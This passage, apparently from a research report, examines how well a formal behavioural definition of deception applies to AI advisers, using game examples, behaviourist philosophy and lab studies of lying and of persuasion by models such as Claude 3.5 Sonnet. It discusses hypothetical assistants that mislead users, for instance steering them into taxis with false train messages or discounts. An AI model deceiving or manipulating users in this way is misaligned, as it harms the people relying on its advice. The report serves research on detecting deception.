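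The employer's rule makes the user accept a claim she doesn't believe. The company tells its staff to follow the assistant's travel advice unless they know it is wrong. This user suspects it is wrong but doesn't know, so she takes the taxi. Ward and colleagues could defend the test's result, that she believes the train is cancelled, because they equate belief with acceptance and she does act as though it were cancelled. But if the company's rule had no exception, she would have taken the taxi even knowing that the train was running, and the test would have found that she had no belief about it. Under the test, amending the company's travel policy would therefore change her belief about the train even though her opinion of it stayed the same.

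### Deterrence that counts as deception

Unlike the employee's case, deterrence involves no false claim. An earlier example showed that it can change T's behavioural belief without changing T's credence. It can also satisfy the whole definition of deception, as in a variant of the war game constructed for this report. S is weak with probability 0.6, and only S knows its type. As before, T gains 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one, and nothing otherwise. T expects 0.6 from attacking and 0.4 from not attacking, so it would attack. S gains 2 if T does not attack. Before T decides, S can destroy a bridge in full view of T, which reduces S's payoff by 0.5. T would then have to cross the river by boat, which would reduce its gain from attacking a weak S to 0.5.

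Suppose S destroys the bridge whatever its type. T learns nothing about S's strength, so its credence that S is strong stays at 0.4. It now expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from attacking and still expects 0.4 from holding back, so it holds back. S gets 1.5, whereas it would get nothing if it left the bridge standing and T attacked. Neither side gains by switching, so these policies form a Nash equilibrium.

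Let φ be "S is strong", and suppose that S is in fact weak. The conditions for deception are as follows:

1. **S intends to bring about T's decision.** If T were certain to hold back, S would leave the bridge alone and save 0.5.
2. **T believes φ, and φ is false.** T holds back, as it would if it knew that S was strong. If it knew that S was weak, it would attack, because even by boat it would gain 0.5 rather than nothing.
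3. **S does not believe φ.** It destroys the bridge whether it is strong or weak, so its decision does not respond to φ.

Under the definition, S therefore deceives T about its strength. But T correctly thinks that S is probably weak. It holds back because it now gains less from attacking, which most people would call deterrence.

In the original war game, a weak S arguably kept T from learning that it was weak, because an honest S would have retreated and revealed its weakness. The same argument doesn't work for the bridge, because S's obvious alternative is to leave it standing whatever its type, and T would learn nothing from that either.

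The 2022 definition of an incentive to deceive gives the same result. S influences T's decision by destroying the bridge. If T could observe S's type, it would attack a weak S and spare a strong one with or without the bridge, so S would have no influence. Under that definition, S's influence is signalling, and S has an incentive to deceive T because T spares every S instead of only the strong ones. The definition attributes the influence to T's ignorance, which is necessary for it, but S has exploited that ignorance without adding to it.

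The verdict depends on how much the bridge matters to T. Let a be T's gain from attacking a weak S once the bridge is down. T holds back if 0.6a is less than 0.4, that is, if a is below two thirds. It would attack an S it knew was weak if a is above zero. Between these limits, the loss of the bridge is only a partial deterrent, and the case counts as deception under the definition. If a is negative, because the harm from crossing would outweigh the benefit of victory, the deterrent is complete. T would then hold back even from an S it knew was weak, so the responsiveness condition fails and the case does not count as deception.

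The same thing can happen to the train user. Suppose the assistant doesn't mention trains and offers her €10 off a taxi. Her credence that the 18:00 is running is 0.6. If it is running, taking it would leave her €20 better off than a taxi at the normal fare. If it isn't, the wasted trip to the station would leave her €20 worse off. Without the discount, going to the station is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = €4 more to her than the taxi. With the discount, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −€6, so she takes the taxi. If she had known that the train was running, she would have gone to the station, because the train would still have left her €10 better off than the discounted taxi.

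Under the test, she counts as believing that the train is cancelled, although she thinks it is probably running. If the assistant makes this offer whether or not the train is running, and wouldn't have paid for the discount if she had been taking a taxi anyway, it also meets the other conditions. An honest discount then counts as deception about the timetable.

### Objections to behaviourism

Philosophers discussed cases like these in the mid-twentieth century, when some held that statements about the mind mean the same as statements about how people are disposed to behave. In this theory, called logical behaviourism, "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that she will drink water if someone offers it to her. One standard objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces to works that Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach published in 1957, is that a belief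 leads to behaviour only in combination with desires and other beliefs. Gene may believe that it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. The behaviourist can specify that people who believe it will rain take an umbrella if they want to stay dry. But this account of the belief mentions a desire, and a behavioural account of that desire would have to mention beliefs.

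Causal games partly avoid this objection because the modeller states what T wants. If the game includes Gene's love of rain, he would leave his umbrella behind whether he knew it would rain or knew it would not. Under the test, leaving it behind is therefore not a sign that he expects sunshine, but it is not a sign that he expects rain either. His decision, like that of the user with the suitcases, depends entirely on what he wants.

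The phrase "had T known φ" is also still slightly circular, since most philosophers regard knowledge as a kind of belief. This causes no problem inside a game, where "knowing" only means that the modeller has added an information link. With people, the link has to be something like a departure board, which works only on those who believe what it shows. If a user is convinced that the board is broken, she will ignore it, and an experimenter who uses the board to find out what she would do if she knew the truth will get the wrong answer.

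Other objections concern beliefs that hardly affect behaviour. The encyclopedia's entry on belief mentions a person who has recently become paralysed, a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong, and an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice. The homebody's belief, like the curious user's, is ordinary, and no decision is ever likely to depend on it.

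In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam (1965) imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat, and who mention their pain only in calm and pleasant voices. He then imagined people who suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word, though they are in pain and know it. Putnam concluded that a statement that someone is in pain implies no statement about behaviour, not even one about what people normally do.

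He compared pain to a disease. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. So "polio" had meant whatever normally caused the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves, and a cause can be present without its usual effects. If belief works the same way, the user's belief that the train is cancelled is a state that normally sends people to find a taxi, and she can be in that state while walking to the station.

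Putnam also denied that hidden pain would be impossible to detect and therefore meaningless to talk about. Scientists might find human brain waves that they could decode into people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned the super-spartans' brain waves into coherent English complaints about pain, the best explanation would be that they were in pain. This is an argument for using evidence other than overt behaviour, and Ward and colleagues deliberately avoid such evidence in their definition.

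Pain is a feeling and a belief need not be, so Putnam's story does not settle the question for beliefs. A behaviourist can also answer that dispositions show only in the right conditions. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and the Muscovite would say what he thought if it were safe. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* similarly argues that behaviourists have typically claimed only that a person's state of mind makes some discoverable difference to how they are disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain moans. This seems right as a defence of behaviourism, but it doesn't help the two-part test much, because the test requires the difference to show up in the particular decision that the modeller has put into the game.

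Galen Strawson imagines "weather watchers", intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a keen interest in the weather but can't act and aren't disposed to. He used them mainly to argue against the idea that wanting something consists in being disposed to act, and Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the argument succeeds. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, supports the same conclusion with a more familiar case. Someone may sincerely want a friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet to be true, for the friend's sake, although nothing anyone does could make it true.

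The weather watcher story applies to beliefs as well, since a weather watcher can expect rain. But weather watchers can't be agents in a causal game, because they have no actions, and Sahbane and colleagues treat agents as systems that would adapt their policies if their actions influenced the world differently. A theory of agents in games can reasonably leave weather watchers out. Leaving out the curious user is harder to justify, because that user is an agent in every sense, and an AI system could repeatedly lie to them successfully without meeting the definition of deception.

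Many philosophers who still think of belief as a set of dispositions have responded by widening the set. On their view, believing that the train is cancelled includes being disposed to feel surprise on seeing it leave, to draw conclusions from the cancellation and to say silently to oneself that it is cancelled. That would cover the curious user, but Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that it does not yield a satisfactory theory of belief. It would also be hard to apply in a causal game, because a feeling of surprise is not a decision and researchers who log a user's choices have no record of it.

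### Counting a sincere answer as a decision

A modeller who wants to keep to decisions can add more of them. The simplest addition is an answer to a question. Suppose a friend asks each user, "Is the 18:00 cancelled?", and she sincerely answers yes or no. At the bridge, someone asks T whether S is strong. If we treat the action and the answer as one combined decision, the test gives these results:

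| Target | Actual decision | If it knew φ was true | If it knew φ was false | Two-part test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with suitcases | Taxi, "yes" | Taxi, "yes" | Taxi, "no" | Believes φ |
| Curious user | "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" | Believes φ |
| User with a habit | Station, "yes" | Taxi, "yes" | Station, "no" | No belief either way |
| User with an employer's rule | Taxi, "no" | Taxi, "yes" | Station, "no" | No belief either way |
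| T at the bridge | Hold back, "no" | Hold back, "yes" | Attack, "no" | No belief either way |

The user with the suitcases and the curious user now count as believing the claim, and the false positives are gone. Only the user with a habit is still misclassified, because her action and her answer suggest opposite beliefs.

We could correct her case by using only what she says, but sincere answers and conduct can conflict in ways that leave it unclear what a person believes. Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is systematically racist in her spontaneous reactions and judgements. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing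 person. Philosophers disagree about whether such delusions are beliefs. Always going by what people say would assume, without argument, that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent and that Capgras patients believe in the impostor.

A more basic difficulty is that defining belief in terms of sincere answers is circular, because a sincere answer is one that expresses what the speaker believes. Putnam argued similarly that even if a sincere report of pain guarantees that the speaker is in pain, this helps the behaviourist only if sincerity can itself be explained in terms of overt behaviour. If the test did not require sincerity, it would attribute to the Muscovite whatever opinions he thought it safe to express. An experimenter can instead pay for accurate answers, using the scoring rules already described, but then has to assume something about how much the person values the payments.

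The method has practical drawbacks too. Someone has to ask the question, and asking may change the answer. When her friend asks, a user who had not thought about the train again may begin to wonder whether the assistant could be wrong. The modeller must also decide in advance which propositions to ask about. And the method is of little use if T is an animal, or a program that only makes job offers.

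Finally, better evidence of what the user believes doesn't fix the problem with the intention condition. The assistant wants taxi rides and has no interest in what the curious user tells her friend. If what she tells her friend is her only decision, the assistant doesn't intend to cause it, so the case still doesn't count as deception under the definition. The definition would have to require instead that S intends T to form the belief, as the usual account of deception does.

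### Extending the time covered

Instead of adding a question, a modeller can wait for a later decision that depends on the belief. The user with the suitcases may also have a ticket for the 18:00, and apply the next morning for a refund on the grounds that the train did not run. She would have done the same if she had known by then that it was cancelled, but not if she had known that it ran. Her application therefore shows that she believes the train was cancelled, which her taxi ride did not show. The user with a habit may reveal her belief within minutes, if she remembers the message halfway to the station and turns back.

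But a later decision is evidence of a later belief. Suppose the user with the suitcases hears from a neighbour that evening that the 18:00 left on time, so she doesn't apply for a refund. Her recorded decisions are then the same as those of someone who never believed the assistant. Conversely, a user who doubted the assistant at 17:30 may apply for a refund because of a mistaken news report she reads at 19:00. To connect a refund application to the assistant's message, the modeller has to assume that the belief persisted and had no other source, and can't establish either from decisions alone.

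The modeller must also specify when T would have learned the truth. If the user who trusted the assistant had known at 17:30 that the train was running, she would have caught it, used her ticket, and never had to decide whether to claim a refund. The modeller can avoid this by adding the information link only to the later decision, which means asking what she would do if she learned the truth while filling in the form. But then each decision needs its own modified game.

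Covering more time also slows automatic checking. Each extra chance event with two outcomes, such as whether the neighbour calls, doubles the number of settings to check, so 20 such events multiply it by more than a million.

No period of observation is certain to be long enough to reveal a belief. The homebody may live to ninety without making a decision that depends on churches in Nice. A finding that T has no belief would always be provisional, because a later decision could reveal one. A developer who checks a new assistant for deception can't wait for its users to apply for refunds if the purpose is to stop a deceptive system before it does harm.

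### Asking about many possible decisions

The missing evidence might instead come from decisions that T never faces. If the user had no suitcases, she would take a taxi only because of the message. If the curious user had to travel, she would take a taxi too. The doubtful employee would go to the station if the employer's rule didn't exist, and T would attack if the bridge were still standing. In each case, the imagined decision fits the ordinary verdict better than the actual decision does.

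Some philosophers also support this approach. Daniel Dennett holds that a person has a belief if attributing it captures a pattern in their behaviour. For example, Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. Any one of these actions could have another explanation, but together they make sense if she believes that a hurricane may be coming.

A definition like this has to specify which decisions count. Suppose we ask what T would do at the bridge if attacking a weak S were worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. T's credence that S is weak is 0.6, so it would hold back in the first three cases and attack in the other two. It would attack in all five if it knew that S was weak, so the responsiveness condition holds in each case. If we go by the majority of these decisions, T counts as believing that S is strong. If we had listed only values of 0.8 or more, T would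 count as believing that S is weak. We could avoid choosing a list by finding the value at which T switches from holding back to attacking, but that would measure T's credence instead of giving a yes-or-no belief.

The definition also has to limit how far the imagined situations may differ from the real one. Taking away the suitcases changes only the user's circumstances, but Gene's belief about the rain shows in his behavior only if we imagine that he dislikes getting wet, which changes Gene. Milligan points out that without limits, one could say that he is now disposed to create universes, since he would do so if he became a god with that purpose. Strawson requires that the imagined conditions not turn something into an agent, which excludes the weather watchers from the repair. Milligan argues that less drastic changes need a further limit, though not a ban on all changes in the person.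 Even a disposition to applaud at the end of an opera depends on a change in the person, who has to notice that it has ended.

Whatever the limits are, the imagined change must not change the user's belief. Suppose we give the curious user an important meeting to reach by train. She might then stop taking the assistant's word for it, check the railway's website and go to the station. This imagined user no longer believes what the real one believes. To exclude her for that reason, we would already have to know what the real user believes.

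The same problem arises when a modeller computes the imagined decisions. To work out that T would attack if the bridge were standing, the calculation above used T's credence of 0.6 that S was weak. The modeller has therefore derived the decisions from the beliefs they were supposed to reveal. If T is a program, the modeller can avoid this by rerunning it, although a program trained for one task may not respond sensibly to another. If T is a person, researchers mostly have to ask what that person would do, so the evidence is again a verbal answer.

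Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, have a way of avoiding the circle that Chisholm identified. The philosopher David Lewis developed it from an idea of Frank Ramsey's. One first writes down a theory of how beliefs, desires and behaviour affect one another. For the train user, it might include these claims:

- A message from a trusted source tends to cause the belief that the train is cancelled.
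- This belief and a desire to arrive on time tend to cause a taxi ride, unless the person has a stronger reason to go to the station.
- The belief also tends to cause the answer "yes" when a friend asks whether the train is cancelled, unless the person wants to hide it.

One then replaces each mental term with a variable, so the theory becomes the claim that there are states x, y and so on with these causes and effects. This claim is called a Ramsey sentence, and it refers only to messages, behaviour and the relations among the unnamed states. It defines beliefs and desires together, so neither has to be defined before the other. A person believes that the train is cancelled if they are in whatever state has the causes and effects assigned to x.

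This would give the ordinary verdict in most of the cases above. The message put the user with the suitcases in state x, whatever she then did. T at the bridge is not in the corresponding state, because nothing has happened that tends to make anyone think S is strong. The two-part test can't use these facts, since it depends only on what T decides and would decide, not on how T came to decide it. This approach requires a theory of how users form beliefs and act on them, with the belief as a separate state between the message and the decision. Ward and colleagues wrote their definition to avoid needing such a theory.

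## Laboratory games that record both beliefs and choices

In some economic experiments, people make a choice and also say what they believe, often with a reward for accuracy. The experimenter sets the payments, so an observer knows how much money a player gets from each outcome, though not what else the player cares about. The observer can then infer the player's beliefs from the choice and at least partly check that inference against the stated beliefs.

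### Messages about two options

In a sender–receiver game, the sender (S) knows how much each of two options, A and B, would pay each player, but the receiver (T) does not. The sender tells the receiver either that A will earn the receiver more money or that B will. The receiver then picks an option, and the experimenter pays both players accordingly.

Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) used this game to test two extreme views of lying: Augustine and Kant's view that every lie is wrong, and the economist's assumption that people care only about their own payoff. The sender always earned more from B and the receiver always earned more from A. Senders lied more often when they had more to gain and less often when the receiver had more to lose, which fits neither view. About 80% of them expected the receiver to follow their message, and a similar share of receivers did, according to Sutter's *Deception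 through telling the truth?!* (2007).

Sutter repeated the experiment in Germany with 570 people and three of Gneezy's payment schemes. While the receivers were deciding, he asked the senders which option they expected their receiver to pick and how many receivers out of 100 they expected to follow a sender's message. He did not pay them for accurate answers. The receivers knew nothing about the payments except what the message told them, and never found out whether it was true.

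| | Low stakes | Costly to receiver | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A pays sender / receiver | €5 / €6 | €5 / €15 | €5 / €15 |
| Option B pays sender / receiver | €6 / €5 | €6 / €5 | €15 / €5 |
| Pairs | 96 | 96 | 93 |
| True message, expects receiver to follow it | 31% | 36% | 9% |
| True message, expects receiver to do the opposite | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| False message, expects receiver to follow it | 41% | 33% | 56% |
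| False message, expects receiver to do the opposite | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Receivers who followed the message | 67% | 75% | 74% |

As a group, the senders predicted the receivers well. About 70% expected the receiver to follow their message, and 72% of receivers did.

The senders who told the truth are the most informative here, because the same true message can come from a generous sender who expects trust or a selfish one who expects distrust. At low stakes, 44% of them expected the receiver to do the opposite of what the message recommended, and at high stakes 79% did. An observer who saw only the message and assumed that truthful senders expect to be believed would therefore have been wrong about most of them at high stakes. If the observer had instead assumed that all senders are selfish, and so tell the truth only when they expect disbelief, that would have been wrong for more than half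 of the truthful senders at low stakes.

### Deceiving with the truth

Sutter argues that senders who tell the truth because they expect the receiver to do the opposite are trying to deceive. Gneezy's measure, the share of senders who send the false message, does not include them. Counting every sender who expected the receiver to pick B raises the rate of attempted deception from 44% to 67% at low stakes and from 59% to 89% at high stakes.

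A sender might send a true message while expecting the receiver to pick B for other reasons, such as refusing to lie whatever the consequences or thinking that the receiver will pick B regardless of the message. Senders also stated their expectations after choosing a message, so some of the answers may be wishful thinking. A truthful sender at high stakes would earn an extra €10 if the receiver did not follow the message, and may have hoped for that.

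Sutter ran the game again with 342 people in teams of two or three and filmed the sender teams as they discussed what to do. Of the 68 sender teams, 52 sent the true message, and 37 of those expected the receiver team to pick B. In 34 of those 37 discussions, team members argued that the truth would earn them more money because the receivers would not believe it. The other three teams wanted to avoid lying. No team mentioned that the receivers might ignore the message.

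The teams' discussions are better evidence of motive than answers given afterwards, because they took place before the decision. They are weaker evidence about individuals, because teams had more reason to send a true message in the hope that it would be disbelieved. Only 44% of sender teams expected the receivers to follow the message, compared with 70% of individual senders. Some teams, all of which sent the truth, also noticed that this reasoning could continue indefinitely. If the receivers expect a true message sent in the hope of disbelief, they should follow it, in which case the senders should lie, and so on.

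The trick works only when there are two options and the players have opposed interests. With three options, a receiver who distrusted the message "A is best" would still have to choose between the other two.

### Distrustful receivers and truthful deceivers

Let φ be "B pays the receiver more", which is false under all three payment schemes. Suppose a receiver gets the true message and picks B. She would pick B if she knew that φ was true and A if she knew that φ was false, so by the behavioural test she falsely believes φ. This result is correct if she picks B because she thinks the sender is lying.

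Other receivers may pick B for no particular reason. In a similar experiment, Hurkens and Kartik had receivers say in advance what they would do after each message. According to Sutter, about a third would have picked the same option after either message. A receiver who always picks B may think there is only a 50% chance that it pays more, so her choice isn't evidence of the payments she expects. The test still attributes a belief to her, and whether that belief is true depends on which letter she likes.

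Hurkens and Kartik's method reveals the receiver's whole policy. A distrustful receiver picks B after the true message and A after the false one, while one who likes B picks it after both. The behavioural test does not use this difference.

Many receivers could be ignoring the message. In Sutter's experiment with individuals, 28% of receivers did not follow it. If a third of all receivers ignored the message and their choices matched it half of the time by chance, they would account for 17 of those 28 percentage points. Sutter did not ask receivers what they believed, so his data can't distinguish those who ignored the message from those who distrusted it.

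A truthful sender who intends to mislead raises a different problem. Suppose she wants B and sends the true message, and the receiver does the opposite of what it suggests and picks B. The receiver then has a false behavioural belief, as the definition of deception by Ward and colleagues requires. The sender does not believe φ, because her decision does not respond to it. If the receiver's two payments had been swapped, making φ true, she would still have wanted B and sent the same message.

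The remaining condition is intention, which requires that the sender would have acted differently if the receiver's choice had been guaranteed. Messages cost nothing in this game, so if the receiver were certain to pick B, a sender who cared only about money would have no reason to prefer either message. Whether she meets the condition then depends on how the definition treats ties.

Suppose the sender also cares slightly about honesty. If B were guaranteed, a sender who had lied to get it would switch to the true message, so by the definition she intended the receiver to pick B. But a sender who had told the truth to get B would still tell the truth. By the definition, she did not intend the receiver to pick B and so deceived no one, even if she chose her message for the same reason that 34 teams gave on film. The definition misses her intention because her preference for honesty would have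 led her to send the same message.

Sutter acknowledges that he is measuring attempts, whereas deception in the usual sense requires success. One can estimate how often the attempts succeeded by assuming that receivers were equally likely to follow true and false messages. At high stakes, 56% of senders lied and expected the receiver to follow, and 74% of receivers followed, which gives successful lies in about 41% of pairs. Another 32% of senders told the truth hoping to be disbelieved, and 26% of receivers did not follow the message, which adds 8%. So senders tried to deceive in nearly nine out of ten pairs, and these attempts led to the choice the sender wanted in about half of all pairs, though some of those receivers may have picked B without believing anything.

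### How often people act on their stated beliefs

In other experiments, people predict an opponent's move, and researchers check whether their own move was a best response to that prediction, meaning that no other move had a higher expected payoff. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games in which both players chose simultaneously from three options. Wolff and Folli (2024) survey such results in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* and report that these players made a best response to their own stated beliefs 52% of the time, or 59% when they stated their beliefs first. Choosing at random would have produced a best response 33% of the time.

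Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people's stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions. Roughly, players acted as though all of the opponent's moves were equally likely, but when asked to predict the opponent's move, they expected the opponent to have thought about the game.

An invented example shows how this affects the behavioural test. Ruth chooses Up or Down, and her opponent chooses Left or Right. Up pays Ruth £6 against Left and £2 against Right, while Down pays her £1 against Left and £5 against Right. If she treats Left and Right as equally likely, she expects £4 from Up and £3 from Down, so she chooses Up. An experimenter then asks what the opponent will do. Ruth looks at the opponent's payoffs for the first time, notices that Right is usually better for the opponent, and gives it a probability of 80%. At that probability, her expected payoff is £2.80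 from Up and £4.20 from Down.

Ruth would choose Up if she knew her opponent would play Left, and Down if she knew her opponent would play Right. She chose Up, so by the test she believes her opponent will play Left, but when asked, she says her opponent will play Right.

Even if people's actions were perfectly consistent with their stated beliefs, that would not be enough to validate the test, because people can sensibly act as though something were true while thinking it unlikely, as homeowners do when they insure against fire.

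Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found more consistency. In ten games with three options each, 67.2% of choices were best responses to the players' stated beliefs. *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, an earlier account of part of this research, describes the games in which the two players always divided £12. Most of the 80 students who played had no training in game theory. Each predicted how many of the ten people in the other group would choose each option. One game, picked at random, paid up to £2 for an accurate prediction and up to £11 for the player's own choice. In these games, 73% of choices were best responses, but the share was only about half in the two games where players could not simplify the game by ruling out options that were bad whatever the other player did.

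Best-response rates from different experiments are hard to compare because random choice produces more best responses when there are fewer options. The table below groups the rates that Wolff and Folli collected and one from their own experiment. The last column rescales each rate so that random choice scores 0% and perfect consistency scores 100%.

| Options | Rate from random choice | Best responses to stated beliefs | Rescaled |
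|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 57%, 75%, 89% | 14%, 50%, 78% |
| Three | 33% | 52% to 69% | 28% to 54% |
| Four | 25% | 56%, 68% | 41%, 58% |

Stated beliefs clearly have something to do with choices, since every rate is better than chance. But in most of these experiments, somewhere between a quarter and a half of all choices did not fit what the player said. (The highest rate, 89%, comes from games with only two options.)

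### Why actions and stated beliefs differ

**Noise.** People sometimes make a mistake or choose carelessly. In Rey-Biel's experiment, each player faced one of two games in which one of the player's own options paid more than the others whatever the opponent did. Twelve of the 80 passed it up. No belief about the opponent could justify that choice, so an observer who tried to infer one would be inventing it. (Some of the twelve may have liked a different option because it guaranteed them a fixed payment.)

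Economists often assume that people choose wrongly 5% to 10% of the time, which is not nearly enough to explain the rates in the table. The rates are easier to explain if people make more mistakes when mistakes cost them little. Rey-Biel's players lost only about £0.30 per game, on average, by departing from the best response to their stated beliefs, while the worst possible choices would have cost them nearly £3. If this explanation is right, a choice is better evidence of belief when the options differ greatly in value. It also suggests that laboratory games, in which people play for a few pounds or euros, may understate how closely people follow their beliefs when more is at stake. But noise is not the whole explanation, because the 2004 version of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's paper uses a statistical model that allows for noise and still rejects the hypothesis that actions and stated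 beliefs are consistent.

Best-response calculations assume that players care only about their own money. A player with social preferences, who also wants to be fair or to increase the players' combined payoff, may act on their beliefs and still appear inconsistent. In Sutter's game, for example, some senders told the truth even though they expected the receiver to follow their message, knowingly giving up €1 or €10. Such choices still depend on the player's beliefs, and an observer who learned what the player cared about could infer those beliefs correctly.

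Rey-Biel reduced the role of social preferences by having players divide a fixed sum, so no choice could raise the total and each extra pound for the opponent cost the player a pound. Whether the game offered an equal split also made no difference to play. In the published figures, 69% of choices in these games were best responses, compared with 65% in games where the total varied. Social preferences might explain that difference, but they can't easily explain the 31% of choices in the fixed-sum games that weren't best responses.

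Like Ruth, a player may choose without thinking about the opponent and form a prediction only when the experimenter asks for one. The behavioural test would then attribute a belief to a player who had none when choosing. If this happened often, people's choices should match their stated beliefs more often when they state the beliefs first. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker varied the order of the tasks to check this. Stating beliefs first raised the rate of best responses to those beliefs from 52% to 59%, and mostly had no significant effect on which actions people chose.

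Rey-Biel found no effect of order. Half of his players chose in all ten games before anyone mentioned predictions, and they played much like the others. But his basic comparisons involved only ten players on each side, so they could have missed a large difference. By his calculation, the test would not have detected a change from 3, 2 and 5 people choosing the three options to 1, 7 and 2. The results on order suggest that asking people for predictions does not greatly change how they play. They don't show that players who were not asked had formed predictions, because asking may produce a belief that the person then fails to use.

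Stated beliefs may also fail to match choices because the beliefs were poorly elicited. In that case, the choice may reflect what a person believes while the stated belief does not. Many people find it hard to put a number on a belief, and a risk-averse player who earns money from both tasks may state a belief that pays off if the choice goes badly. Rey-Biel thought his results might differ from those of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker partly because he asked how many people out of ten would choose an option, which is easier to think about than the probability that one person will. He also used small whole numbers of pounds instead of an experimental currency. He changed the question, the currency and the type of game at once, so we can't tell from his data which change mattered. Low consistency is not an argument against inferring beliefs from choices to the extent that poor elicitation causes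 it.

### Asking twice

Wolff and Folli expected people to act more consistently with their beliefs if they had more information. In their game, 55 people chose one of four boxes in each of 24 rounds, and won €7 if they picked a different box from a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment. The best response was the box they thought this participant was least likely to have chosen. Before each round they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. Afterwards they gave a probability for each box, with a further €7 at stake under a scoring rule. When the stated belief implied a single best response, people had picked it 68% of the time. The amount of information made no difference on average.

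Wolff and Folli explain conflicts between people's choices and reported beliefs by proposing that a person often has no single credence to report. Most people are sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But someone who gives their football team a 50% chance of winning might say 60% when thinking about the season so far, and 33% when thinking about an injured striker. In Wolff and Folli's model, people draw a fresh credence from such a range whenever they need one, so they may act on one draw and report another. Their choices and reports conflict more often when the range is wider.

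Suppose there are two options, and a person's draw favours the wrong one, judged by the average of the whole range, with probability ε. The action and the report agree if both draws are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε².

If ε is 0.2, the action and the report agree 68% of the time, although the action matches the person's average credence 80% of the time. Under this model, comparing actions with reports therefore exaggerates how often actions misrepresent beliefs, because the reports are unreliable too. The action always matches the credence the person had when choosing, but it is a poor guide to anything more lasting, such as what the person will say or do about the same matter an hour later.

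The model also explains why information had no overall effect. Evidence that supports a person's belief narrows the range, but evidence against it can widen the range until there is enough to change the person's mind. Wolff and Folli devised the model after seeing these results, so they needed new data to test it.

In a second experiment, 58 people reported their probabilities, then reported them again seven seconds later without any new information. Between the two reports, 74% of participants changed which box they considered least likely in at least two of the six rounds, and 52% did so in at least half of the rounds. Across all participants, the two reports agreed on the least likely box in only 57% of rounds. Participants read in the second question that the researchers were interested in whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged some of them to change their answers.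 But people whose choice of box had fitted their first report were less likely to change that report, which the model predicts and the prompting would not easily explain.

A third experiment asked people how certain they were of their probabilities. They acted more consistently in rounds where they felt more certain than usual, but only by about four percentage points for a typical increase in certainty. Under a rule set in advance, the researchers excluded 30 of the 110 participants who, in at least half of the rounds, had picked the box they considered most likely to produce a match, which is the worst choice in a game that rewards avoiding one. These participants may have misunderstood the game or the question, so neither their choices nor their reports reliably show what they believed.

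Stating a belief is itself a choice, which people make for a reward, with limited attention and based on whatever comes to mind. When a person's stated belief doesn't match their choice in the game, the experimenter has to judge which is better evidence of what they believe. Averaging repeated answers to the same question would reduce noise, but asking repeatedly may lead people to reconsider.

The beliefs in these consistency experiments are also about what an opponent will do, and the games involve no message. The sender–receiver games do have a message, but the receiver knows nothing else about the options and can't check whether the sender is honest. People who take advice outside the laboratory, from a friend or an AI system, usually know something about the subject and often have some experience of the adviser. A direct test of the behavioural definition would record receivers' choices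 and also ask for their credence in the message, whereas Sutter put his questions about beliefs to the senders.

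## Studies of people advised by AI systems

Someone who takes advice from an AI system is in much the same position as the receiver in Sutter's game, except that the adviser can argue its case and answer questions. Most experiments on AI advice record either what people think afterwards or what they do. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of chatbots and environmental behaviour, cautions that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable.

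### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of advice that people follow. This share also counts people who would have made the same choice anyway. If 60 people in 100 would choose option A without advice, and 70 choose it when an assistant recommends it, the share is 70%, but the advice may have changed only ten decisions.

Psychologists who study advice between people often ask for an answer, give the person advice, and then ask again. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, use this method with AI assistants. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight that a person gives to the advice:

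weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Tom guesses 1760 for the signing of the US Constitution, an assistant tells him 1800, and he settles on 1790. The weight is 30/40, or 0.75. (The right answer is 1787.)

The weight is different from Tom's credence in what the assistant told him, although the two can be equal. Suppose he loses money in proportion to the square of his error. If he thinks there is a 75% chance that the assistant has the exact year, and would otherwise trust his own guess, his best answer is 1790. Ulla starts from the same guess but treats both years as rough estimates. She gives the assistant's estimate three times the weight of her own, so she also answers 1790, although she thinks it very unlikely that the year was exactly 1800.

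The two-part test can't distinguish Tom from Ulla either. Both would have answered 1800 if they had known that the assistant was right, but neither gave that answer, so by the test neither believes the assistant was right. Only a person who adopts the advice exactly, with a weight of 1, can pass.

### Quizzes with false advice

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a human persuader or with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer. Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

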